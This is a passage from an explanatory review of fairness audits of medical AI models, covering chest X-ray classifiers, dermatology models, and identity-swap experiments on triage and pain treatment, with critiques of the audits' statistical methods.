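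The underdiagnosis gap is calculated only from images that show the disease, so the sample for Black women is even smaller than 16 images. If eight of the 16 showed an enlarged cardiomediastinum, one more miss would raise the miss rate for Black women by 12.5 percentage points.

The p-values suggest far more certainty than this. For the comparison involving Black women and white men, Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ from a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be higher than those in another. But a model has only one underdiagnosis gap on a set of images. The only lists of gaps the paper describes come from bootstrapping, in which a program 1,000 times draws 666 images at random from the original 666, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. The test almost certainly compared these recalculated gaps.

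That would explain the tiny p-values, because a computer can draw any number of bootstrap samples from the same few patients. In the usual version of the test, two lists of 100 values that do not overlap give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁴, and two such lists of 1,000 values give one below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The p-value depends on the number of bootstrap samples as well as the size of the difference, so it is a poor guide to whether the gap would reappear in another 666 patients.

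At least one of the confidence intervals also looks wrong. For multiple nodules, Yang and colleagues report a gap of 24.1 points with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0, based on 102 images. If half of those images were of women and the model missed 54% of the nodules in one sex and 30% in the other, the interval should extend about 19 points on either side of the gap.

With samples this small, chance alone can easily produce a sex gap above 5 points. For a finding with 100 images, divided equally between the sexes, and a true miss rate of 30% in both, it would do so about six times in ten. Some of the 48 findings have many more images, so chance is unlikely to explain all 31 gaps, but it probably explains many of them. Chance can't plausibly explain age gaps above 20 points in 45 of the 48 findings, so the evidence for a difference by age is much stronger than for a difference by sex.

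MIMIC-CXR has plenty of images, but CheXzero was trained on them. The group sizes that Yang and colleagues give for their main MIMIC-CXR analysis, such as 53,935 images of patients over 80, cover the whole collection. So CheXzero had seen most of these X-rays in training, along with the reports from which the program took the disease labels. This probably lowered its error rates, though it could have narrowed or widened the gaps between groups. It might also explain why CheXzero had smaller gaps than the conventional classifier only on MIMIC-CXR. Yang and colleagues describe the test images in that comparison as unseen in training, but the published CheXzero trained on 377,110 images, more than the 357,167 they count in all of MIMIC-CXR.

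The comparison with radiologists also depends on how readily each calls disease. A radiologist who does so readily will miss few people in any group, and so cannot have a large underdiagnosis gap. The model's gap depends in the same way on its cut-off. To show that the model is less fair than a radiologist, researchers would need to set its cut-off so that both miss the same share of patients overall.

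These problems most weaken the claims about Black women and about radiologists. The broader pattern on "no finding" is harder to dismiss, because Yang and colleagues saw consistent gaps on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr, three datasets that CheXzero was not trained on. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also found much the same pattern with a different kind of model.

### AUC gaps and error-rate gaps

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, reached a milder conclusion. They tested six dual encoders, including CheXzero and MedCLIP, on six conditions in 8,950 MIMIC-CXR images. They used only the official test split to avoid images the models might have trained on. Average AUCs ranged from 0.54 for CXR-CLIP, barely better than guessing, to 0.83 for MedCLIP, with CheXzero at 0.78.

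Accuracy varied with patients' age in a similar way across the models. Gaps by sex and race seemed smaller, except for Asian patients, for whom the models often did much better or much worse than average. For each disease, the sample included few Asian patients and few patients aged 18 to 25, so the differences for these groups may be due to chance.

Both audits tested CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR, and their findings on sex and race seem to conflict, but they used different measures. Sourget and colleagues compared AUCs, which stay the same when all of a group's scores shift together. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a cut-off, which even a tiny shift can change when scores lie close together, as in these invented scores for two groups of eight patients.

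| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUC | Missed at a cut-off of 0.502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 0.503, 0.505, 0.507, 0.509 | 0.495, 0.497, 0.499, 0.501 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Group F | 0.499, 0.501, 0.503, 0.505 | 0.491, 0.493, 0.495, 0.497 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

The scores in group F are all lower by just 0.004, yet the model misses half of its ill patients.

In CheXzero, one error rate rises as the other falls, which suggests that a whole group's scores have shifted relative to the cut-off. If the model were simply worse at reading young women's X-rays, it should both miss more diagnoses and raise more false alarms. For age, the model may have shifted scores and also be worse at reading some groups' X-rays, since Sourget and colleagues found AUC gaps as well.

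The invented scores are close to 0.5 because real ones are. Sourget and colleagues found that CheXzero, MedCLIP and CXR-CLIP gave nearly every patient a probability of around 0.5, and that none of the six models was well calibrated. This may be partly due to how they calculated the probabilities, since they describe applying the softmax function to the two similarities but do not mention a scaling factor. Without one, the probability of 0.88 in the earlier pneumonia example would be 0.505.

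Bunched scores do not by themselves create a gap between groups. If a developer chooses the cut-off using real patients' scores, the gap depends on how far scores shift between groups relative to their spread within each group. But bunching makes the models harder to use safely. A doctor cannot interpret a probability of 0.505, and a hospital that adopted a standard cut-off of 0.5, or rounded its own to two decimals, could change every group's error rates without noticing.

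Equal AUCs therefore don't guarantee that patients in different groups fare equally well. Patients are affected by the error rates once a doctor or a program acts on a score.

### The dispute over prevalence and labels

A dispute over the 2021 audit produced two main explanations for lower scores in some groups. In their critique, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the audit could not distinguish a biased model from biased data.

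They object that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues applied a single cut-off to groups with very different disease prevalence. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) gives the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" in each group.

| Patient group | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| Men | 37.1% | 9.9% |
| Black | 44.3% | 11.7% |
| White | 34.6% | 9.4% |
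| Aged 18 to 40 | 63.4% | 20.5% |
| Over 80 | 22.9% | 3.7% |

In each comparison, the group with more missed disease in the MIMIC-CXR audits also has a higher share of healthy X-rays. A model that has learned to associate young lungs with health will give young patients lower disease scores, and using the same cut-off for everyone will then miss more of the young patients who are ill. This happened to group C in the earlier example, even though the probabilities were correct. The table also shows that prevalence differs most by age, which fits the relative sizes of the gaps in missed disease.

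Racial groups can also differ in age and sex. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) reports that Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are on average 2 to 5 years younger than white and Asian patients, and that 60% of them are women, compared with 43% of white patients. Part of the race gap may therefore be due to age and sex. A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also focuses on confounding. An audit could address this by comparing Black and white patients of the same age and sex, but that requires many images. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) uses a CheXpert test set balanced by race and sex, in which each image shows only one of five diseases. Those restrictions limited the set to 450 images.

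Bernhardt and colleagues consider biased labels a more serious problem than prevalence. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill, but their doctors missed 20 of them, so the reports describe those 20 as healthy. A perfect model would flag all 100, and an audit based on the reports would count 20 false alarms. A model that copied the doctors would miss the same 20, but the audit would find no errors and would rate this biased model above the perfect one. This happens whenever the test labels come from the same reports as the training labels, as in the 2021 audit and in Yang and colleagues' analysis of MIMIC-CXR.

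In this example, though, biased labels hide underdiagnosis rather than create it. They would make the neglected group appear to have too many false alarms, but both audits found that it had fewer. To produce that pattern, the model would have to underdiagnose the group more than the doctors did, giving lower scores even to patients whose disease the doctors had caught. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest this and call it bias amplification. It is possible, but differences in prevalence could produce the same pattern.

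Some labels are also wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the program that labeled CheXpert agreed only moderately with radiologists on the label "no finding" (an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody had checked whether such programs work equally well for all patient groups.

The pattern reversed on the NIH images, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and that very few of the test images came from patients over 80. The reversal supports the view that the pattern depends heavily on the dataset, and it makes a fixed bias against women a poor explanation.

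The 2021 audit had already argued that unequal underdiagnosis is undesirable even where prevalence differs, because the people the model misses are still harmed. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences for patients could be equally bad, but argue that the remedy depends on the cause. If prevalence is responsible, a developer can adjust the cut-offs or reweight the training data. If the labels are wrong, having experts relabel the images is probably the only effective remedy.

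Separate cut-offs for each group are complicated to use. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the number of cut-offs multiplies with each added attribute. Two sexes, four racial categories and five age bands make 40 groups, or about 17 images per group on average in a test set of 666. Doctors would also need to know each patient's race, which patients do not always report consistently.

Equalizing miss rates could also make groups less equal on another measure, because fairness measures conflict when prevalence differs. In the 2021 audit, the models generally missed a larger share of the illnesses of women and the young, but among the patients they cleared, men and older people were more likely to be ill, a gap that equal miss rates could widen.

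Bernhardt and colleagues seem right that the 2021 audit could not establish a cause for the gaps, and the same seems true of the later audit of CheXzero. The gaps still matter, because a hospital that used either model with one cut-off for all patients would probably miss a larger share of its young patients' illnesses.

### Skin images

Skin photographs avoid some of these difficulties because a biopsy can establish the diagnosis without relying on a report about the image. Their main weakness is that few of them show cancer on dark skin.

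*Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, asking for three ranked diagnoses for each. The model's first choice was correct for 100% of melanomas on the lightest skin (Fitzpatrick types 1 and 2), 29% on types 3 and 4, and 43% on types 5 and 6. These percentages are based on very few melanomas. The only counts that fit the paper's confidence intervals and test statistics are 5 of 5, 2 of 7, and 3 of 7.

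The researchers compared these rates with a z-test, which is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable, gives p-values of about 0.03 for the lightest group against the middle group and 0.08 for the lightest against the darkest. The z-test gave 0.038 for the second comparison. The result is a reason to collect more images of melanoma on dark skin, but the size of the gap is almost unknown.

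GPT-4o correctly decided whether a lesion was melanoma in 71% of images of the lightest skin and 42% of images of the darkest. Very few of the lesions were melanomas, so most of this difference must come from lesions that GPT-4o wrongly called melanoma. The paper warns about missed cancers on dark skin, but its numbers for those are its weakest, and it has clearer evidence of false alarms. Even that evidence is imperfect, because the mix of diseases varied with skin type. For example, there were no images of basal cell carcinoma on skin types 5 and 6. When the researchers asked only whether GPT-4o had correctly classified lesions as benign or malignant, they found no significant disadvantage for dark skin.

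In an earlier and even smaller test, *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cirone, Akrout and colleagues (2024) tried 20 prompts on three images each. GPT-4V recognized melanoma on both light and dark skin. LLaVA, an open general-purpose model, recognized it on light skin but gave uncertain answers for dark skin. With only 60 combinations of prompt and image, the test can show that a failure is possible but can't show how common it is.

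*Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had more data on sex and age. It tested ChatGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.6 on 972 close-up images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The models had to choose among melanoma, an ordinary mole and a benign keratosis (a harmless growth).

| | All patients | Women | Men | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 and over |
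|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 48% | 47% | 50% | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 58% | 55% | 60% | 55% | 53% | 62% |

Wan and colleagues found no significant differences in ChatGPT-4's accuracy between patient groups and described it as generally unbiased. But random guessing would be right a third of the time, and accuracy only moderately above that leaves little room for differences between groups. The sample of 411 images of women and 561 of men is also too small to rule out a true sex gap of up to about 10 percentage points.

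They did conclude that LLaVA-1.6 was biased by sex, because it recognized ordinary moles in 50% of women's images and 59% of men's, with a reported p-value of 0.005. That p-value seems to be an error. Recalculating the test from LLaVA-1.6's published accuracies gives about 0.14. ChatGPT-4 had an almost identical gap on the same images, 43% against 52%, with a reported p-value of 0.141.

Overall accuracy can also hide the most serious errors. LLaVA-1.6 recognized 41% of melanomas in patients aged 60 and over but 21% in patients under 40. This gap could be dangerous, but only 24 melanomas in the test set came from the younger group, and the difference across age groups was not statistically significant. Wan and colleagues ran each test once and acknowledge that several images may come from the same patient.

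Accuracy does not simply decline from light to dark skin in dermatology models either. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports its model's accuracy for each Fitzpatrick skin type on part of a public image collection.

| Fitzpatrick type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53% | 46% | 55% | 54% | 49% | 48% |

Accuracy is lowest for skin type 2, which is light. If the skin types were merged into "lighter" and "darker" groups, as is usual, both groups would average 51%.

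Dermatologists who judged the older SkinGPT-4 on 300 cases rated it lower on dark skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that their ratings differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest tones. The ratings covered not only diagnostic accuracy but also how useful the answers would be to doctors and patients. However, they depend on the dermatologists, who may themselves be less certain about some skin tones.

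Some developers now report accuracy for the group their model serves worst, which keeps a good average from hiding a bad result. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 41.4% on one dataset and a fivefold improvement in this measure over standard models on another. The ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline accuracy, because an increase from 5% to 25% would also be fivefold.

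The skin studies provide only weak evidence of how large the gaps are in any current model. GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4 are several generations old, and results on five melanomas cannot be carried over to their successors. It is still reasonable to expect worse performance on dark skin where training images are scarce.

### Why a gap exists

An audit can find a gap without revealing its cause. Sourget and colleagues' results on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) suggest one cause unrelated to how a model responds to race or sex. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube visible on later X-rays. Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better in images with drains than in those without, which suggests that they use the drain as a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a diagnosis without being evidence of the disease. If women in some hospital were X-rayed before treatment more often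 than men, such a model would miss more of their collapsed lungs, and an audit would record a sex gap even though the model had responded only to the drain.

Equal error rates are just as ambiguous. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open systems, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and MedGemma 1.5, yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Whenever LLaVA-Med gave an answer, it was yes. A model that always answers yes is useless, but it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds because it flags every patient in every group, ill or healthy.

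Overall accuracy is not necessarily enough to tell whether a model uses the image at all. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, close to the 58.2% scored by MedGemma 1.5, which received the images. Auditors of a generative model therefore need to establish that it uses the image before they interpret an accuracy gap between patient groups, or the absence of one.

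In newer systems, a gap between patient groups could arise in more places. Some of these systems are agents, in which a language model uses several specialized programs to examine an X-ray and combines their results. *DUCX* (2026) audits such agents and divides the gap in their final answers into parts associated with the tools an agent is exposed to, the transitions between tools, and the language model's reasoning. This helps a developer decide which component to examine, but it does not show whether a component responds to the patient's identity or to something correlated with it, such as age, disease severity or image quality.

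Yang and colleagues suspect that CheXzero's ability to recognize race, sex and age from an X-ray contributes to its missed diagnoses. Their audit results are consistent with this, but differences in prevalence, labels or images could also explain them. Real patients differ in many ways at once, and an audit of real images cannot change only a patient's race or sex and run the model again.

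## Experiments that change only the patient's stated identity

In an identity swap, a researcher takes one patient's case, changes only the words that give the patient's race, sex or another attribute, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. The symptoms, test results and images stay the same, so disease severity and image quality cannot explain a difference in the answers, whereas in an audit they could.

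If the answers differ consistently, the changed words are the cause. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because the disease may be more common in one group. Changing the text also tests only the response to a stated identity. Any image still shows the original patient, so a model that can recognize sex from an X-ray may receive text about a woman together with an X-ray of a man.

A single changed answer is much weaker evidence. In one *MedQA-MM* (2026) example, GPT-5.4-mini changed its diagnosis of a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough after the researchers added a racial or ethnic label. But they chose this case because it was a clear example, and a generative model can give different answers to the same prompt.

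### Separating an effect from random variation

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's answers change when the case stays the same. They ran a medical agent, which assessed patients, ordered tests and prescribed drugs, ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with identical wording each time. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of the yes-or-no decisions. The rate was 2.2% for transfers to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If 9% of a model's answers change after an identity swap, the swap may therefore not have caused any of the changes.

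It would also be a mistake to conclude that a model is fair because a swap changes no more answers than a repeated run does. Let p be the probability that the model recommends admission for one version of a case, and q the probability for the other. The two answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half the sum in square brackets is the average rate at which the model's answer changes when the same version of a case is run twice. Identity adds only the last term, which is small because it is the square of a fraction. Suppose a model admits the patient in 50% of runs when the text describes a white patient and 60% when it describes a Black patient. If 1,000 such cases are run once in each version, about 500 pairs of answers will differ, compared with 490 from random variation alone. Ten extra changes would be hard to notice. But the model will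 admit only the Black patient in about 300 pairs and only the white patient in about 200. Random variation alone would split the changed answers roughly evenly, so this imbalance is clearer evidence of an identity effect than the total number of changes.

McNemar's test checks for such an imbalance, but it can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different cases and cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that one run of each version is enough to test for an average effect across many cases. To learn whether identity affects the answer in a particular case, researchers need many runs of both versions.

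Swaps have another source of noise, because replacing "man" with "woman" changes the wording of the prompt as well as the patient. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style cases, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They also reanalyzed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, about as many as chance would produce.

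These results are a good reason to distrust studies that report only how many answers changed. The 14.9% and 14.1% don't measure the direction of the changes, so they don't show that gender has no effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues tested for direction in a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies, and found a clear gender bias.

### A large experiment in radiology

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment with medical images that changes only the patient's stated identity, in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They collected 330 quiz cases published in the journal *Radiology* between 1998 and 2024, and excluded 44 whose diseases mainly affect one sex. For each of the remaining 286, they wrote eight versions of the medical history, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic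 labels (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two sexes. The label always came at the start of the history, and nothing else changed.

Three general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosed every version from the images and, separately, from a written description of what the images showed. The researchers used three prompts. The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, the "self-consistency" prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the third told it to think step by step. The researchers ran everything three times, which produced 123,552 answers, and three radiologists judged whether each answer was correct.

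| Range of accuracy across all versions and prompts | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written description of the images | 80.5–82.3% | 53.3–56.6% | 53.1–57.8% |
| With the images themselves | 48.3–51.4% | 24.1–26.5% | 24.7–28.9% |

Accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points across combinations of race, sex and prompt, which suggests that identity made little difference. By comparison, each model's accuracy fell by roughly 30 points when it was given the actual images instead of an expert's description.

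Horiuchi and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs, separately for each model, prompt and condition. Ten differences by race and four by sex were statistically significant. In four of the ten racial differences, the models were less accurate for Black patients, more often than for any other group. Six of the ten occurred under the basic prompt, among female patients whose cases included images. No difference was significant under the step-by-step prompt. The researchers conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases and that step-by-step prompting may reduce them.

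### What 288 comparisons can show

A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant, but about 5% of tests will fall below 0.05 by chance even if identity has no effect. Horiuchi and colleagues ran 288 tests and did not correct for that number, which they acknowledge might overstate the bias. Of these tests, 216 compare racial groups, because four groups make six pairs, and each pair is tested across two sexes, three models, three prompts and two conditions. The other 72 compare the sexes within each racial group. The last three rows of this table divide the same 288 tests by prompt.

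| | Tests | Significant results expected by chance | Significant results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 216 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Sex | 72 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Basic prompt | 96 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Self-consistency prompt | 96 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 96 | 4.8 | 0 |

Across the 288 tests, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, and the study found 14. The p-values also fit this explanation. If there were no real effects, about three p-values should fall below 0.01, but the lowest that Horiuchi and colleagues report is 0.02, so none of the results would survive any standard correction for multiple testing. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the models diagnosed any group less accurately.

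The tests are also correlated, because many of them reuse the same numbers. With images and the basic prompt, Gemini was right in 28.9% of cases for Hispanic women, its highest figure for any group. That figure contributes to three of the 14 significant results, the comparisons of Hispanic women with white women, Black women and Hispanic men. The ten racial differences come from only five of the 36 sets of six comparisons. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them cluster, so the total can easily be well above or below 14.

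Clustering matters most for the claim about prompts. If the 96 tests for each prompt were independent, chance would produce ten or more significant results about 2% of the time and would produce no significant results less than 1% of the time, so the contrast between the basic and step-by-step prompts would look meaningful. With correlated tests, both outcomes are more likely, but it is hard to say by how much without the original data.

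Counting significant results is a poor way to compare prompts. With images and the basic prompt, GPT-5's odds of a correct diagnosis for Black women were 0.90 times those for white women, a barely significant difference (p = 0.0496). With the step-by-step prompt, the ratio was 0.95, which was not significant. But a direct test of the difference between the two ratios, treating the estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.5. Among men, the ratio for Black against white patients moved slightly the other way, from 0.94 to 0.92. It is doubtful that GPT-5 was biased under the basic prompt, and the data don't show that step-by-step prompting removed a bias.

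The finding about Black patients is similarly weak. They appear in five of the significant comparisons and have the lower accuracy in four. If a fair coin decided each comparison, they would have the lower accuracy in at least four of the five 19% of the time.

These results do not show that the models are unbiased. For a model with an accuracy of about 50%, the study's confidence intervals typically allow a true difference of 2 or 3 percentage points in either direction, which could affect many people if hospitals used the model widely. Average accuracy can also hide an effect, since it stays the same when a racial label changes one wrong diagnosis to another, or helps in some cases and hurts in as many others. Horiuchi and colleagues note that the models had probably seen these published cases in training. If a model has memorized the answer to a case, its diagnosis is less likely to change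 with the patient's stated race.

### True and false skin types

In dermatology, researchers can test whether stating a patient's skin type helps the model as well as whether it does harm. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) used 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Dermatologists had assigned each photograph to one of three groups of Fitzpatrick skin types: I–II (the lightest), III–IV or V–VI (the darkest). ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each examined every photograph four times, once with no skin type in the prompt, once with the true one and once with each of the two false ones. A reviewer who did not know which prompt the model had received scored the resulting 5,248 lists of three possible diagnoses from 0 to 3, depending on where the correct diagnosis appeared.

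The true skin-tone label did not significantly improve the scores. The odds of a higher score were 1.16 times those without a label (95% interval 0.95 to 1.40). A false label one group away from the true one had almost no effect (odds ratio 0.99). Labeling the lightest skin as the darkest, or the reverse, gave an odds ratio of 0.88 (interval 0.70 to 1.12).

The most worrying result comes from 97 photographs of cancers on the lightest and darkest skin. With an extreme false label, ChatGPT dropped the correct diagnosis from its list for ten cancers and added it for two, compared with its answers without a label (McNemar's test, p = 0.043). Gemini dropped it for six and added it for five. The researchers ran each prompt only once, but the test allows for random changes, which should be equally likely in both directions. A greater weakness is that they tested two models, and correcting for that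 would double the p-value to 0.086. They describe the result as exploratory, and it needs a repeat with more cancers. A list without the correct diagnosis could also still include a different cancer, so dropping the diagnosis did not always mean overlooking cancer.

A much larger difference appeared when the prompt didn't mention skin type. Gemini's average score for cancers was 2.10 on the lightest skin, 2.09 on the middle group and 0.65 on the darkest. ChatGPT's scores were 1.37, 1.45 and 0.69. This part of the study is an ordinary audit, so a different mix of cancers on dark skin could explain some of the gap. But it includes 48 cancers on the darkest skin, far more than the earlier tests of GPT-4o, and the models are much newer. The gap does not depend on the prompt stating the patient's skin type, and stating it correctly did not noticeably improve overall accuracy.

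### Triage

Most experiments on triage and treatment use only written cases, even though many of the models they test can also accept images. The results therefore apply only indirectly to medical vision-language models.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reports the best known of these experiments. A language model wrote 500 emergency cases, and physicians checked 200 of them. The researchers then made 24 versions of each case, one that gave no identity and 23 that described the patient by race, gender identity, income, housing or sexual orientation. Nine other models answered four questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, how much testing the patient needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to order a mental-health assessment.

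The largest differences by far were in recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for homeless patients than for patients with no stated identity, and 41% more likely for transgender men. High-income patients were more often advised to have advanced tests such as CT scans. Race had a much smaller effect on urgency. Across all models, being Black raised the urgency score, toward faster care, by less than two percentage points. With so many answers, even a difference that small is statistically significant.

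Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a later version of the study, which used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the main patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, which distinguishes them from the radiology results. Some of the extra mental-health assessments could reflect real differences in need, but it is harder to find a medical reason why income should affect who gets a scan when the symptoms are the same.

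*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service with a factorial design, which uses every combination of the facts being varied. The patient was a man or a woman and was described as Black or given no race. The versions also varied whether family or friends played down the symptoms and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care. The 16 versions of each of the 60 cases produced 960 answers, and every answer was used in all four comparisons.

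Relatives' opinions had a strong effect in borderline cases, changing the recommendation in 32 of 240 answers, compared with 8 of 240 when no such opinion was given. Race and gender had no significant effect. In cases that clearly needed care within two days, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for the others. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds of this error for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to about 7.5 times the odds for the others.

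The interval is wide because the errors were concentrated in very few cases. Of the 35 answers that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned one patient with a severe asthma attack and five concerned a patient with a complication of diabetes. The asthma case had only 32 versions, so ChatGPT Health's answers to it varied too little to show much effect of race or gender. The study is strong evidence that other people's opinions can mislead the service, but it provides little evidence about whether race does.

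A larger experiment in rheumatology also found that framing mattered more than identity. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) ran more than 200,000 queries on 30 cases, each rephrased three times so that the results would not depend on one particular wording. Race, income and language barriers had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected demographic details to distort the answers most. Describing patients as anxious raised the share of answers that attributed symptoms to psychological causes from 4.5% at baseline to 13.1%. If doctors describe women as anxious more often than men with the same symptoms, such a model could treat women worse without responding to their sex.

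None of these experiments shows whether doctors would change their advice too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases in which GPT-4o had swapped or removed the patient's gender or changed the tone of the writing. The models' recommendations changed more than the physicians' did. Tone generally had a larger effect than gender. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when patients described their symptoms in colorful language.

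To check that the rewriting had not changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The models still lost between 1 and 14 points of accuracy on average, while the physicians gained 0.8. The models' losses are informative even though the comparison with physicians is not, since choosing cases where the physicians' recommendation stayed the same guarantees that they will look stable. The study also lacks a plain paraphrase as a baseline, so some of the apparent gender effect may be a response to rewriting in general.

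### Pain treatment

Pain is an obvious subject for identity swaps because doctors in the United States have often undertreated it in Black patients. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and an early version of Gemini assessed 40 patients in pain, each presented with 12 combinations of race and sex. Neither race nor sex affected the models' opioid recommendations. GPT-4 rated pain as more severe than Gemini did, but Gemini recommended opioids more often.

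In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews conducted a far larger audit in November 2026. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning. The most informative part used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a dataset that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment. The researchers presented each case with eight patient identities and compared the results for the white man with those for each of the others. They stated race and sex outright in one condition and used names to suggest them in another.

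None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the study also ruled out differences of more than about a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 10, in how severe the models judged the pain to be. This is a much stronger finding than a nonsignificant result alone. The results for opioid decisions are less precise and do not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points.

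Young and Matthews also corrected for multiple tests within each model, which is a less demanding standard. Six differences remained significant, and all favored Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men when its reasoning was switched on. All six differences appeared when the case stated the patient's race rather than suggesting it only through a name. The researchers suspect that developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

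The audit also shows that the design of a swap can easily produce or hide a difference. Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men with names such as Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Almost all the difference came from the name Greg Baker, which had the lowest average rating of the 16 names. If the researchers had used only that name, they might have reported a bias against white men. In a pilot, they included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. An audit that used those cases would have found no bias, because the models were not assessing the pain.

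The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Copies of Gemma 3 with the same weights also differed. Gemma 3 recommended the higher dose in 6% of answers when it ran in a compressed form on the researchers' computer and in 31% when a commercial provider ran it. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one version applies to the version it uses.

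Results for other models are less reassuring. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen's answers suggested that women needed less pain medication. The original Q-Pain study found racial and gender differences in the answers of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yang, Levy and colleagues repeated that experiment with harmless rewording as a baseline. Four of the five significant demographic effects had a significant counterpart in the baseline, so at least part of the original finding may reflect sensitivity to wording.

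### A diagnosis linked to young women

Wong's experiment shows the clearest effect of a stated identity in this literature. Every prompt described a patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong changed only the last sentence, which gave the patient's age and gender, and ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

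| | Men, 25 | Women, 25 | Men, 38 | Women, 38 | Men, 65 | Women, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 93% | 73% | 100% | 100% |

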